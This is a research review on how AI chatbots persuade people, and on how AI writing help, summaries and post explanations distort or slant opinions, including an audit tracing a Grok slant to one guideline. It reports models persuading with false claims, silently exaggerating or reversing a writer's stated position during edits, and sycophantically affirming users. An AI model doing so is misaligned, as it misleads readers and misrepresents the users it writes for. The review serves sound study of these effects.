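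| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

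When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted models had produced 294 words almost instantly. The limit also cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive model need not be unusually inaccurate.

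Exaggeration may not explain why the models in this study were more persuasive than people. The models used fewer emphatic words (such as "completely") than the people did, although they also hedged less, and adjusting for these features did not reduce their lead. A rewrite that makes a post more emphatic without adding content might therefore gain little persuasive power. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't compare plain and emphatic versions of the same argument.

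The conditions also suited the models. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared passages or type while waiting for a reply, and they did not know the people they were trying to persuade. Still, the models' advantage extended to a small decision about real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

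Asking for facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same fact-heavy instruction to several newer models. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Using more named sources and numbers was also not clearly associated with changes of opinion. The link between the amount of information and persuasion is therefore less general than the British experiments suggest.

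### Answering the other side

Messages can persuade by rebutting opposing arguments as well as by presenting facts for one side. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), Daniel O'Keefe reviewed older experiments with messages written by people. He found that rebutting opposing arguments was somewhat more persuasive than ignoring them, while mentioning them without a rebuttal was generally less persuasive than ignoring them.

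A reader who already believes that a sugar tax hurts poor families will notice if an essay supporting the tax never mentions this. An essay that raises the point and replies that the revenue could pay for school meals may be more persuasive. A model that added such a passage would make the essay both less one-sided and more persuasive. Cutting the passage to sound more confident would make the essay more one-sided and possibly less persuasive.

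It is unclear whether chatbots follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, then compared the ratings with changes in participants' opinions. Hedging and admitting trade-offs were associated with smaller changes, which fits the older finding about unanswered objections. Challenging or rebutting the participant was even more strongly associated with smaller changes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the older research, because a chatbot has more to rebut when the participant resists, so resistance could cause both the rebuttals and the smaller changes. Researchers would have to assign the strategies at random to find out.

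### Is the model a stronger advocate for one side?

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four models on 6,157 Americans. The models argued about two proposals, raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each model argued against the participant's existing view, and the researchers measured how much the share of people on the model's side changed, compared with a placebo group.

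| Model | Towards the Democratic position (percentage points) | Towards the Republican position (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

All four models were roughly twice as effective in the Democratic direction. The people they were used to move left were different from the people they were used to move right, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models have a left-leaning bias and produce better arguments for that side.

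This alone could produce the gap. Suppose opponents of a higher minimum wage are all lukewarm, at −1 on a scale from −2 to +2, while its supporters are all at +2. The model writes equally good arguments for both sides, and each argument moves the readers who disagree with it 1.5 steps towards its position. Both groups end up at +0.5, so 100% of the opponents have switched sides and 0% of the supporters have.

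Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add others. People with conservative views might be easier to persuade, the recruitment website might attract unusual conservatives, or the result might hold only for these two issues. On both issues, the Democratic position was to support the proposal, so a model that argues better for proposals than against them would produce the same pattern.

An earlier experiment by the same team, using older models, also tested messages made by humans. The models raised support for the tuition proposal by 20.3 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. They raised *opposition* to the minimum-wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. The human messages were also more effective in the Democratic direction, and the models' lead over them was similar on the two issues, at 6.8 and 7.7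 points. This suggests that the audience or the issue caused most of the difference between the two sides. This evidence is limited because the comparison is between different issues and the advertisement's figure comes from a previous study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

*The AI's Poker Face* avoids the problem of different audiences by randomly splitting its 616 British participants into four groups. Two groups spoke for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which defended one side or the other. In a third, the model had no assigned position, and the control group did not talk to it. Everyone rated feminism before and afterwards, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Although the model had no instructions to persuade anyone, it moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it defended that view and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite, compared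 with the control group.

Random assignment does not fully remove the influence of readers' initial views, because an audience that already leans toward one side has more room to move away from that side than further toward it.

The transcripts are stronger evidence that the model argued the two sides unequally. When it defended "not far enough", it responded to the reasons given by 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it defended "too far", it did so for only 25%, and it changed the subject in 55% of all conversations. Its instructions for the two sides mirrored each other, so the difference came from the model or, as the paper acknowledges, from a shortage of widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far.

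The two sides can also be compared on accuracy, which depends less on who is listening. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in elections in three countries. Science News reports that they moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

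The chatbots had explicit instructions to be truthful, but their facts were less reliable when they supported the political right, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. In a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai attribute this difference to imbalances in what the models "know".

That explanation is plausible, but there are others. A fact-checker may itself be biased, particularly if it is another language model. One candidate's public case may also contain more false claims, which a chatbot that defends the candidate faithfully will repeat. A less accurate case is not necessarily less persuasive, since participants in the AI Security Institute's study rarely noticed false claims.

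Human arguments for both sides, on the same issue, would help to separate the model's contribution from everything else:

model's own asymmetry = (model for − human for) − (model against − human against)

Suppose a model's arguments move people 12 points in favour of a policy and 6 points against it. If human-written arguments move people 9 and 3 points, the model is 3 points more persuasive on each side, so it adds no asymmetry of its own. If human-written arguments move people 6 points in each direction, the model's 6-point asymmetry probably comes from the model itself.

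The same people should write for both sides, since otherwise one side might get the better writers. The researcher should randomly assign each participant an argument, regardless of what the participant already believes. The researcher can then compare people who start equally far from the position they read, such as someone at 30 on a 0-to-100 scale of support who reads the case for the policy and someone at 70 who reads the case against. The study also needs to cover many issues, including some on which the left wants to keep things as they are and the right wants change.

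### Does a warning protect people from a slanted model?

In the voice study, GPT-4o shifted opinions by 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards "not far enough", even when the researchers gave it no position to take. The change is small, and some of it might come from discussing feminism with anyone, since the control group had nobody to talk to.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) varied the slant deliberately in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Participants worked on political questions with a model that was instructed to answer like a liberal, instructed to answer like a conservative, or given no partisan instruction. They tended to move towards the model's side, even when it opposed their own party. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but this knowledge was not randomly assigned, so the difference may be due to something else, such as education.

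For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on at least one subject, such as rent control or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, depending on the participant's party.

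Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the stronger of the two warnings, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who saw the stronger warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more.

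The experiment varied only what people believed about ChatGPT's politics and kept its instructions the same, so it does not show that a warning protects people from bias. The warning made people less persuaded by an argument that matched the consensus among economists, which in this setting probably left them less well informed. Nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning.

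The content of the warning also appears to matter. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than a general notice that AI models can be biased and that companies try to correct this. Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not protect people much. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and it still shifted their views, though it is unclear whether this would happen in a real campaign. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

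People may be most susceptible to a slant that matches their own politics. A Democrat who learns that a chatbot favours Democrats has little reason to argue back, and might even trust it more. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test warnings that a chatbot favours the reader's own party.

A better test would vary both the model's slant and whether participants are told about it. Half the participants would talk to a balanced model and half to a slanted one, and half of each group would see an accurate description of their model's slant. The description would be useful if it weakened the slanted model's influence without making people dismiss the balanced one.

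## When a model rewrites, summarises or explains a person's words

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the position the model defended. When a model helps someone write, the position is the user's, and the model can change it while appearing only to tidy the prose. A model can also misstate the writer's position when it summarises a product review or explains a stranger's post.

### How AI help changes the way a writer comes across

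The British experiment by Röttger and colleagues is the most thorough test of this so far. In the main study, 1,501 adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions, drawn at random from a list of 100. They expressed each opinion as a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons, and a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on one of these. The participant could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

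A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 traits, from the clarity of the text to the writer's likely income, without being told that AI might be involved. The study compares each AI paragraph with the same person's own paragraph on the same proposition, using readers' ratings rather than a classifier's score. The main analysis leaves out the 15.7% of cases where the writer preferred their own version, since those AI paragraphs would probably never have reached anyone.

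All 29 traits changed significantly. These are some of the changes on the traits that readers rated from 0 to 100:

| Trait | Change with AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also judged writers who had AI help to be more privileged. The help multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 5.3 for education and 4.4 for income.

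The increase in extremity is modest, and much smaller than the increase in how informative the text seemed. It might be harmless if the AI merely helped writers express strong views they already held, so Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. AI help made the impressions less accurate, which is evidence against this explanation.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly with tiny changes, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better than their own version did. Yet when writers rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, they gave an average of 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. People with a job or a reputation at stake might edit more carefully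 than paid volunteers.

The three models distorted impressions by almost the same amount, and the writer's input mattered much more than the choice of model. Averaged over the 20 traits with a 0-to-100 scale, impressions changed by 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, 10.2 when it had the list of reasons, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to "improve", and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite". Writing a full draft before asking for help therefore seems to prevent about half of the distortion.

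The AI also boosted confidence more in writing that had seemed unconfident. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. As a result, the writers sounded more alike as well as more confident.

### Does the distortion persuade?

For the persuasion study, Röttger and colleagues started with the 1,501 pairs in which the AI had worked from a list of reasons, and again dropped those where the writer preferred their own paragraph. For each remaining pair, they averaged the size of the differences between the AI and human versions over the same 20 traits, then kept the 200 pairs with the largest average differences and the 200 with the smallest. Another 7,996 people each read five paragraphs, one of them an off-topic control, and rated their agreement with the relevant proposition before and after each paragraph.

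Overall, the AI versions moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human versions did, on a 100-point scale. The AI's advantage was 2.87 points in the high-distortion pairs and not significant in the low-distortion pairs.

A study of trust found a similar pattern. In each round, 802 readers received 20p and decided how much to send to the author of a paragraph, knowing the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it. They sent the AI-assisted authors 0.58p more than the unassisted ones in the low-distortion pairs and 2.49p more in the high-distortion pairs.

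This study comes closer than any other research on people to linking amplification with persuasion. Each comparison keeps the writer and proposition the same, and the study measures both how far the AI version departed from the original and how much each version changed readers' minds.

However, the link between distortion and persuasion is a correlation across texts. Readers were randomly assigned paragraphs, so the difference in persuasion between AI and human paragraphs is a causal effect. But the amount of distortion was not randomly assigned, and the high-distortion pairs probably differ from the others in several other ways.

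The most important difference is probably the quality of the human originals, since AI changed weak writing the most. Suppose every AI paragraph moves readers by 6 points, strong human paragraphs also move them by 6, and weak ones move them by only 3. The pairs with weak originals would mostly fall into the high-distortion group. The AI's advantage would then be about 3 points in that group and close to zero in the other, even though the AI paragraphs are equally persuasive in both.

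The measure of distortion also covers far more than extremity. Informativeness changed about five times as much as extremity did, so it probably had a large influence on which pairs counted as highly distorted. The AI had worked from a short list of reasons, so it could add its own facts and arguments. In the large chatbot experiments, the most persuasive models were generally those that supplied the most information. The measure also does not distinguish the direction of a change, so a paragraph that made its writer seem much less extreme would count as distorted too.

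To find out whether exaggeration itself persuades, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read paragraphs that are equally clear and informative but differ in how extreme they are.

### Edits that lean one way

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models shift a text towards one side of an issue, rather than whether they make it more extreme. They had nine models draft posts from human-written arguments and improve existing human-written posts, covering 13 contested topics in total. Although the models were told to keep the user's voice and meaning, nearly every combination of model and topic tested showed a significant shift in one direction. For example, the edits tended to favour gun control and disfavour atheism.

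When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so political leaning can hardly explain the whole shift. The model may make posts more positive about whatever they discuss, and the study's classifiers could easily record a warmer tone as support. Most of the models in the Swedish study similarly tended to support whatever the prompt proposed.

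Politics seems to play some part. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the system prompt, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. Editing posts about the same issue under opposite descriptions, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", would help to separate the effect of a political lean from that of a positive tone. A political lean should favour one description and disfavour the other, while a positive tone should favour both.

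Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether a model's stated opinions predict these shifts. They had each model write a statement about each topic that began with "I believe that", and scored it with the same classifiers. The correlation between the stated opinions and the shifts in edited posts was 0.41, so stated opinions accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts to be less favourable. Auditing a model only by asking for its views could therefore miss much of how it changes other people's writing.

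People did not rate the edited posts, and most of the classifiers labelled around 85% of the human-written posts correctly, so it is uncertain how many of these shifts readers would notice. Tsirtsis and colleagues also use a mathematical model to explore how such edits might spread through a social network.

### Why one study finds extreme writers and another finds neutral ones

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 had no AI. Among those who had the model write a large part of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI.

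That figure is a relative increase, and only 27 people counted as heavy users. If 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, an increase of 68.9% would bring the share to about 51%, or roughly 14 of the 27 essays instead of 8.

The comparison also isn't fully randomised. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it, and 12 of them refused to let it write anything. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but would dilute the effect of heavy use.

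Even if both results are right, they need not conflict, because the studies differ in three important ways:

- **What the model received.** Röttger and colleagues' models always had the writer's view in some form. A participant in the essay study could simply ask for an essay on the question, without giving a view, and a chat model will often answer such a request by weighing both sides.
- **What the researchers compared.** One study compares each AI paragraph with the same person's own paragraph. The other compares heavy users' essays with essays by different people, so it can't show whether any individual's position changed.
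- **How they scored the result.** Readers in the British study rated how extreme the writer seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. In the essay study, GPT-4o sorted essays into for, against and neutral, so an essay that moved from mild to fierce support would not have counted as a change.

The same model could easily make people sound more extreme in one situation and more neutral in another, and slant their views as well. Suppose two people's opinions score 0.65 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If they tell the model what they think, it writes texts that score 0.75 and 0.30. The average distance from the midpoint rises from 0.15 to 0.225, and the average score rises by 0.025, so the model has exaggerated both views and leaned slightly in favour. If neither person tells the model what they think, it writes two balanced essays that score 0.50. Researchers who each studied only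 one of these situations would reach opposite conclusions about whether AI makes people sound more extreme.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an editing test that is closer to the other two studies. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Experts had commented on each draft, and the students had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so they could compare the models' revisions with the students' own, a useful baseline that most studies of AI editing lack.

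The students made small, varied revisions to the essays, while the models made larger ones that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

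Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction of the models' revisions as a shift toward support for self-driving cars. The examples they print fit this interpretation, but their main evidence comes from text embeddings, which reflect style as well as opinion. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives, and these changes in style could move every essay's embedding in the same direction without changing the opinion the essay expresses. Scoring the stance of each draft and revision would show whether the opinions changed.

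The models' edited versions contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the original drafts and 24% to 38% more negative ones. This fits the idea that AI editing strengthens the language on both sides, although a count of emotional words can't show what the emotion is about.

### Summaries of other people's opinions

The details a summary omits can change the overall impression. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise Amazon product reviews and interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

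That figure matches the simple average of 12 rates, one for each of six models on each of two kinds of text. The lowest rate was 14.5%, for Llama 3 8B on reviews, in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). The highest, which Alessa and colleagues reported to the paper's peer reviewers, was 45.9%, for Qwen3 4B on interviews. All six models were small or old by late 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the leading chat models.

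Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of the originals and, independently, 8% of the summaries, the labels would differ about 15% of the time even if every summary were faithful. Three of the four models in the earlier version had rates of change between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews. Errors presumably cause fewer changes than this calculation suggests, because GPT-4o-mini may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, and star ratings don't always match the text. Still, only rates well above 15% clearly show that the summaries changed the tone.

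The 26.42% figure also counts every change equally, whatever its direction. The earlier version gives the directions for four models. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, as a percentage of all summaries:

| Change in tone | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9 | 11.2 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5 | 8.6 |
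| Negative to positive | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Positive to negative | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Among the reviews, 7.9% became more favourable and 8.1% less favourable, so there was almost no overall slant. The most common change was towards neutral. The model mostly toned opinions down here, whereas the writing assistants made them stronger, which is another reason not to assume that AI has one typical effect on opinions.

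Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. Seventy participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The abstract says people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary, and UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, repeats the claim. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely. More importantly, the experiment used summaries chosen because they had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Only about 4% of review summaries did this for the four models in the paper's earlier version. The experiment shows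 that a serious change of tone can alter a decision, but not that AI summaries generally make people buy more. Since the most common change was from positive to neutral, summaries might slightly reduce sales.

One likely reason that summaries change a text's tone is the order of its content. If a review begins with praise and ends with the fault that made the customer return the product, a summary that favours the beginning may sound too positive. To test for this, Alessa and colleagues split each text into thirds and compared the embedding of each third with that of the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the first third than to the middle one. However, people often put the main point first too, and one peer reviewer complained that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison.

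The researchers tried 18 remedies. One summarised each third of the text separately and combined the results, which guarantees some space for the ending. Another made the model less likely to use negative words. This might reduce the number of changes in tone, but it could also soften complaints that the customer meant. UC San Diego reports that no remedy worked for every model and task, and that some made the models less reliable in other ways.

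### A slant that came from the instructions

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts its chatbot Grok to give background on another user's post. X has published the instructions it gives Grok, so outsiders can test the effect of each one. Tsirtsis and colleagues did so in one of the few audits that trace a slant to a specific cause.

They collected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account. Grok explained every post five times in three bullet points, producing 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. A factual claim could still count as taking a side. For example, GPT-5.4's instructions included a statistic about the safety of abortion, labelled as support.

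Two measures summarise the results:

support bias = share of pro-life claims about pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims about pro-choice posts

opposition bias = share of pro-life claims about pro-choice posts − share of pro-choice claims about pro-life posts

Support bias measures whether Grok's explanations support one side's posts more often than the other's, and opposition bias measures whether they contradict one side's posts more often. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims in Grok's explanations supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same post, the support bias was 0.24 and the opposition bias was 0.04. Both were statistically significant and favoured the pro-life side.

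These measures detect whether Grok favoured one side, but not whether its replies were one-sided. If Grok had supported every post on both sides, both measures would have been zero, even though no reader would have seen an opposing fact. Grok supported posts far more often than it opposed them on both sides.

The bias scores alone don't prove that Grok treats the two sides differently, because the posts may differ. For instance, pro-life posts might contain more claims that Grok can support with a fact. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore repeated the test four times on the same posts, leaving out one of X's four guidelines each time. Any change in the results should be due to the missing guideline.

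The first guideline, to provide only relevant context, increased the share of neutral claims. The fourth, to provide scientific studies and data, reduced it. The third guideline is for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring whether others approve.) Adding this guideline to the other three increased pro-life claims and reduced both pro-choice and neutral ones. It raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05, and neither bias was significant without it.

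This is strong evidence that the third guideline caused most of the slant on these posts. A flawed judge is a less likely explanation, since the same judge labelled the claims with and without the guideline. But removing one instruction at a time can miss causes. If two guidelines each produced the same slant on their own, removing either one would seem to have little effect. Testing more of the 16 possible combinations would help catch such cases.

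The audit covers 78 posts from 2016 on one topic, so it is unclear whether the guideline has similar effects on posts about other topics, such as immigration or vaccines. The words "mainstream narratives" might favour different sides on different issues, depending on which view Grok treats as mainstream.

X could remove this slant by deleting a sentence, but EU law may not require it to. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", probably doesn't cover slanted text that is neither illegal nor false. The EU's AI Act requires some publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

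### Warnings, instructions and a trained scorer

If a bad instruction causes the distortion, it is easy to delete, but if the distortion comes from the model's training, adding a good instruction may not help. Röttger and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the exaggeration in AI writing assistance.

The first was to warn the writers. In a study of 669 people, some had to acknowledge a notice before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Depending on the group, the notice mentioned distortions that most writers dislike (such as seeming more extreme), distortions that they like (such as seeming clearer), or both. None of the notices significantly changed how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. With around 500 choices per group, the study could have missed a change of about five percentage points, but it rules out a dramatic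 improvement. The notices were also general, and showing writers how extreme their own paragraph would seem to readers might work better.

The second approach was to instruct the model. In a further study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes people sound more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should preserve the writer's position. The models worked from lists of reasons, which had produced the most exaggeration in the main study. AI help made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The instruction may have reduced the exaggeration slightly, but most of it remained.

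In the third method, called reranking, the model wrote ten paragraphs and the system picked the most faithful. The researchers made two scorers for this by training GPT-4.1 on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The other predicted, from the writer's list of reasons, where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The system gave each AI paragraph a penalty by comparing how far the two predictions were from the midpoint of 50, and chose the paragraph with the smallest penalty.

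Suppose the second scorer predicts that the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points above the midpoint. Three of the AI's paragraphs have predicted scores of 85, 76 and 60, so the first two are too extreme by 15 and 6 points, and the third is too moderate by 10. The system multiplies exaggeration by 0.688 and moderation by 0.448, because 68.8% of writers in the main study objected to seeming more extreme and 44.8% to seeming more moderate. The penalties are 10.3, 4.1 and 4.5, so the system picks the paragraph with a predicted score of 76.

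Like any measure of extremity shift, the formula ignores direction. A paragraph that scored 30 would also be 20 points from the midpoint, so it would receive no penalty despite arguing for the other side. This is unlikely to happen often when the model has the writer's reasons, but a version for general use should also check direction.

Reranking reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, or by 54.6% before rounding, even though the second scorer's predictions were off by an average of 9.3 points, more than the distortion it was meant to correct. Errors of that size can cancel out over many paragraphs, but an individual writer might get a paragraph that is considerably too strong or too weak.

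Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 58.9% of the time without any intervention, but only 48.8% of the time with reranking, probably because reranking also removed some of what they valued. It cut the AI's boost to confidence and clarity by about 27% each, and its boost to how knowledgeable the writer seemed by 17%. Readers tend to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so a system that avoids extreme paragraphs will also reject many confident and clear ones.

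This trade-off may be partly avoidable. The system chose paragraphs only by their predicted extremity, without favouring the clearest of the faithful ones. A scorer that also rewarded clarity might recover some of the lost preference, although ten paragraphs may not offer enough variety. It would also help to know how writers respond to a paragraph picked at random from the ten, because asking a model for several alternatives at once might itself produce paragraphs that people like less.

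For now, a company that reduced the exaggeration in this way would have a product its users like less, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to do so. One compromise would be to show writers two labelled versions, one faithful and one more forceful. The failure of the warnings suggests that many people would still choose the forceful version, but they would at least have seen the faithful one.

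## Changing who asks and who is addressed

A chat model often has information about the user, and sometimes about the person who will read the text. A user may mention voting Republican, or ask for a message to a sister. Researchers test whether such details change the writing by using pairs of prompts that differ only in one fact about the user or the recipient.

When a prompt includes the user's opinion, amplification is measured relative to that opinion. Suppose two users each write a sentence about a carbon tax, and a classifier scores the sentences' support for the tax at 0.70 and 0.30. When the model knows nothing about the user, its text about the tax scores 0.55. If its text for the supporter scores 0.65 and its text for the opponent scores 0.40, the model has accommodated both users by moving toward their views, but neither text is more extreme than what the user wrote. If the texts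 score 0.80 and 0.20, the model has amplified both views. A researcher who compared only the two texts would see a gap in either case and could not tell accommodation from amplification.

### From agreement to exaggeration

Sycophancy is a likely cause of amplification. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in which training on human feedback rewards answers that people find agreeable, so a model that helps with a political reply tends to affirm the view already present in the discussion. Agreement becomes amplification when the model adds new reasons and drops the user's doubts. For example, someone who writes "I suppose a carbon tax might help" may get back four reasons why it will help.

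Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested six models with 160 prompts on ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and gravity. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and asked a question that the model had to answer with yes or no and a brief explanation. Every belief appeared in a positive and a negative form. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons that supported the user's view, or on reasons that challenged it. The researchers ran each prompt ten times.

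| Model | Followed the instruction to support or challenge | Agreed with the stated belief when there was no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

In both columns, 50% means no effect. A model that ignored the instructions would comply half the time, because one of the two instructions would match the answer it would have given anyway. A model with fixed opinions would agree with half of the stated beliefs, since each belief appeared alongside its opposite.

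Instructions therefore had a large effect, while a stated belief had very little. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the user significantly more than half the time. (The paper's discussion names Claude instead of Qwen, but its figures contradict this.) The first column combines requests for support with requests for a challenge, but even if Gemini always gave support when asked, its 83.6% means that it challenged the user at least 67% of the time when asked to. These results don't suggest that models generally keep backing a user who asks for a challenge.

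The models followed instructions even on matters of fact. They complied 75% of the time when asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and some explained their answer by citing the geometry of curved surfaces. This is a kind of pliability, but the study can't show amplification, because a "yes" when asked whether abortion is totally justified is no stronger than the belief the user stated.

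Models seem to respond more to a user's view when it is built into the question's wording. *Framing the Narrative* tested prompts that used each side's preferred terms, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and prompts that took one side's premises for granted. Switching from one side's terms to the other's changed the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and switching premises changed it by an average of 1.14 points. Switching terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) found that open models tend to reinforce the premises in a question.

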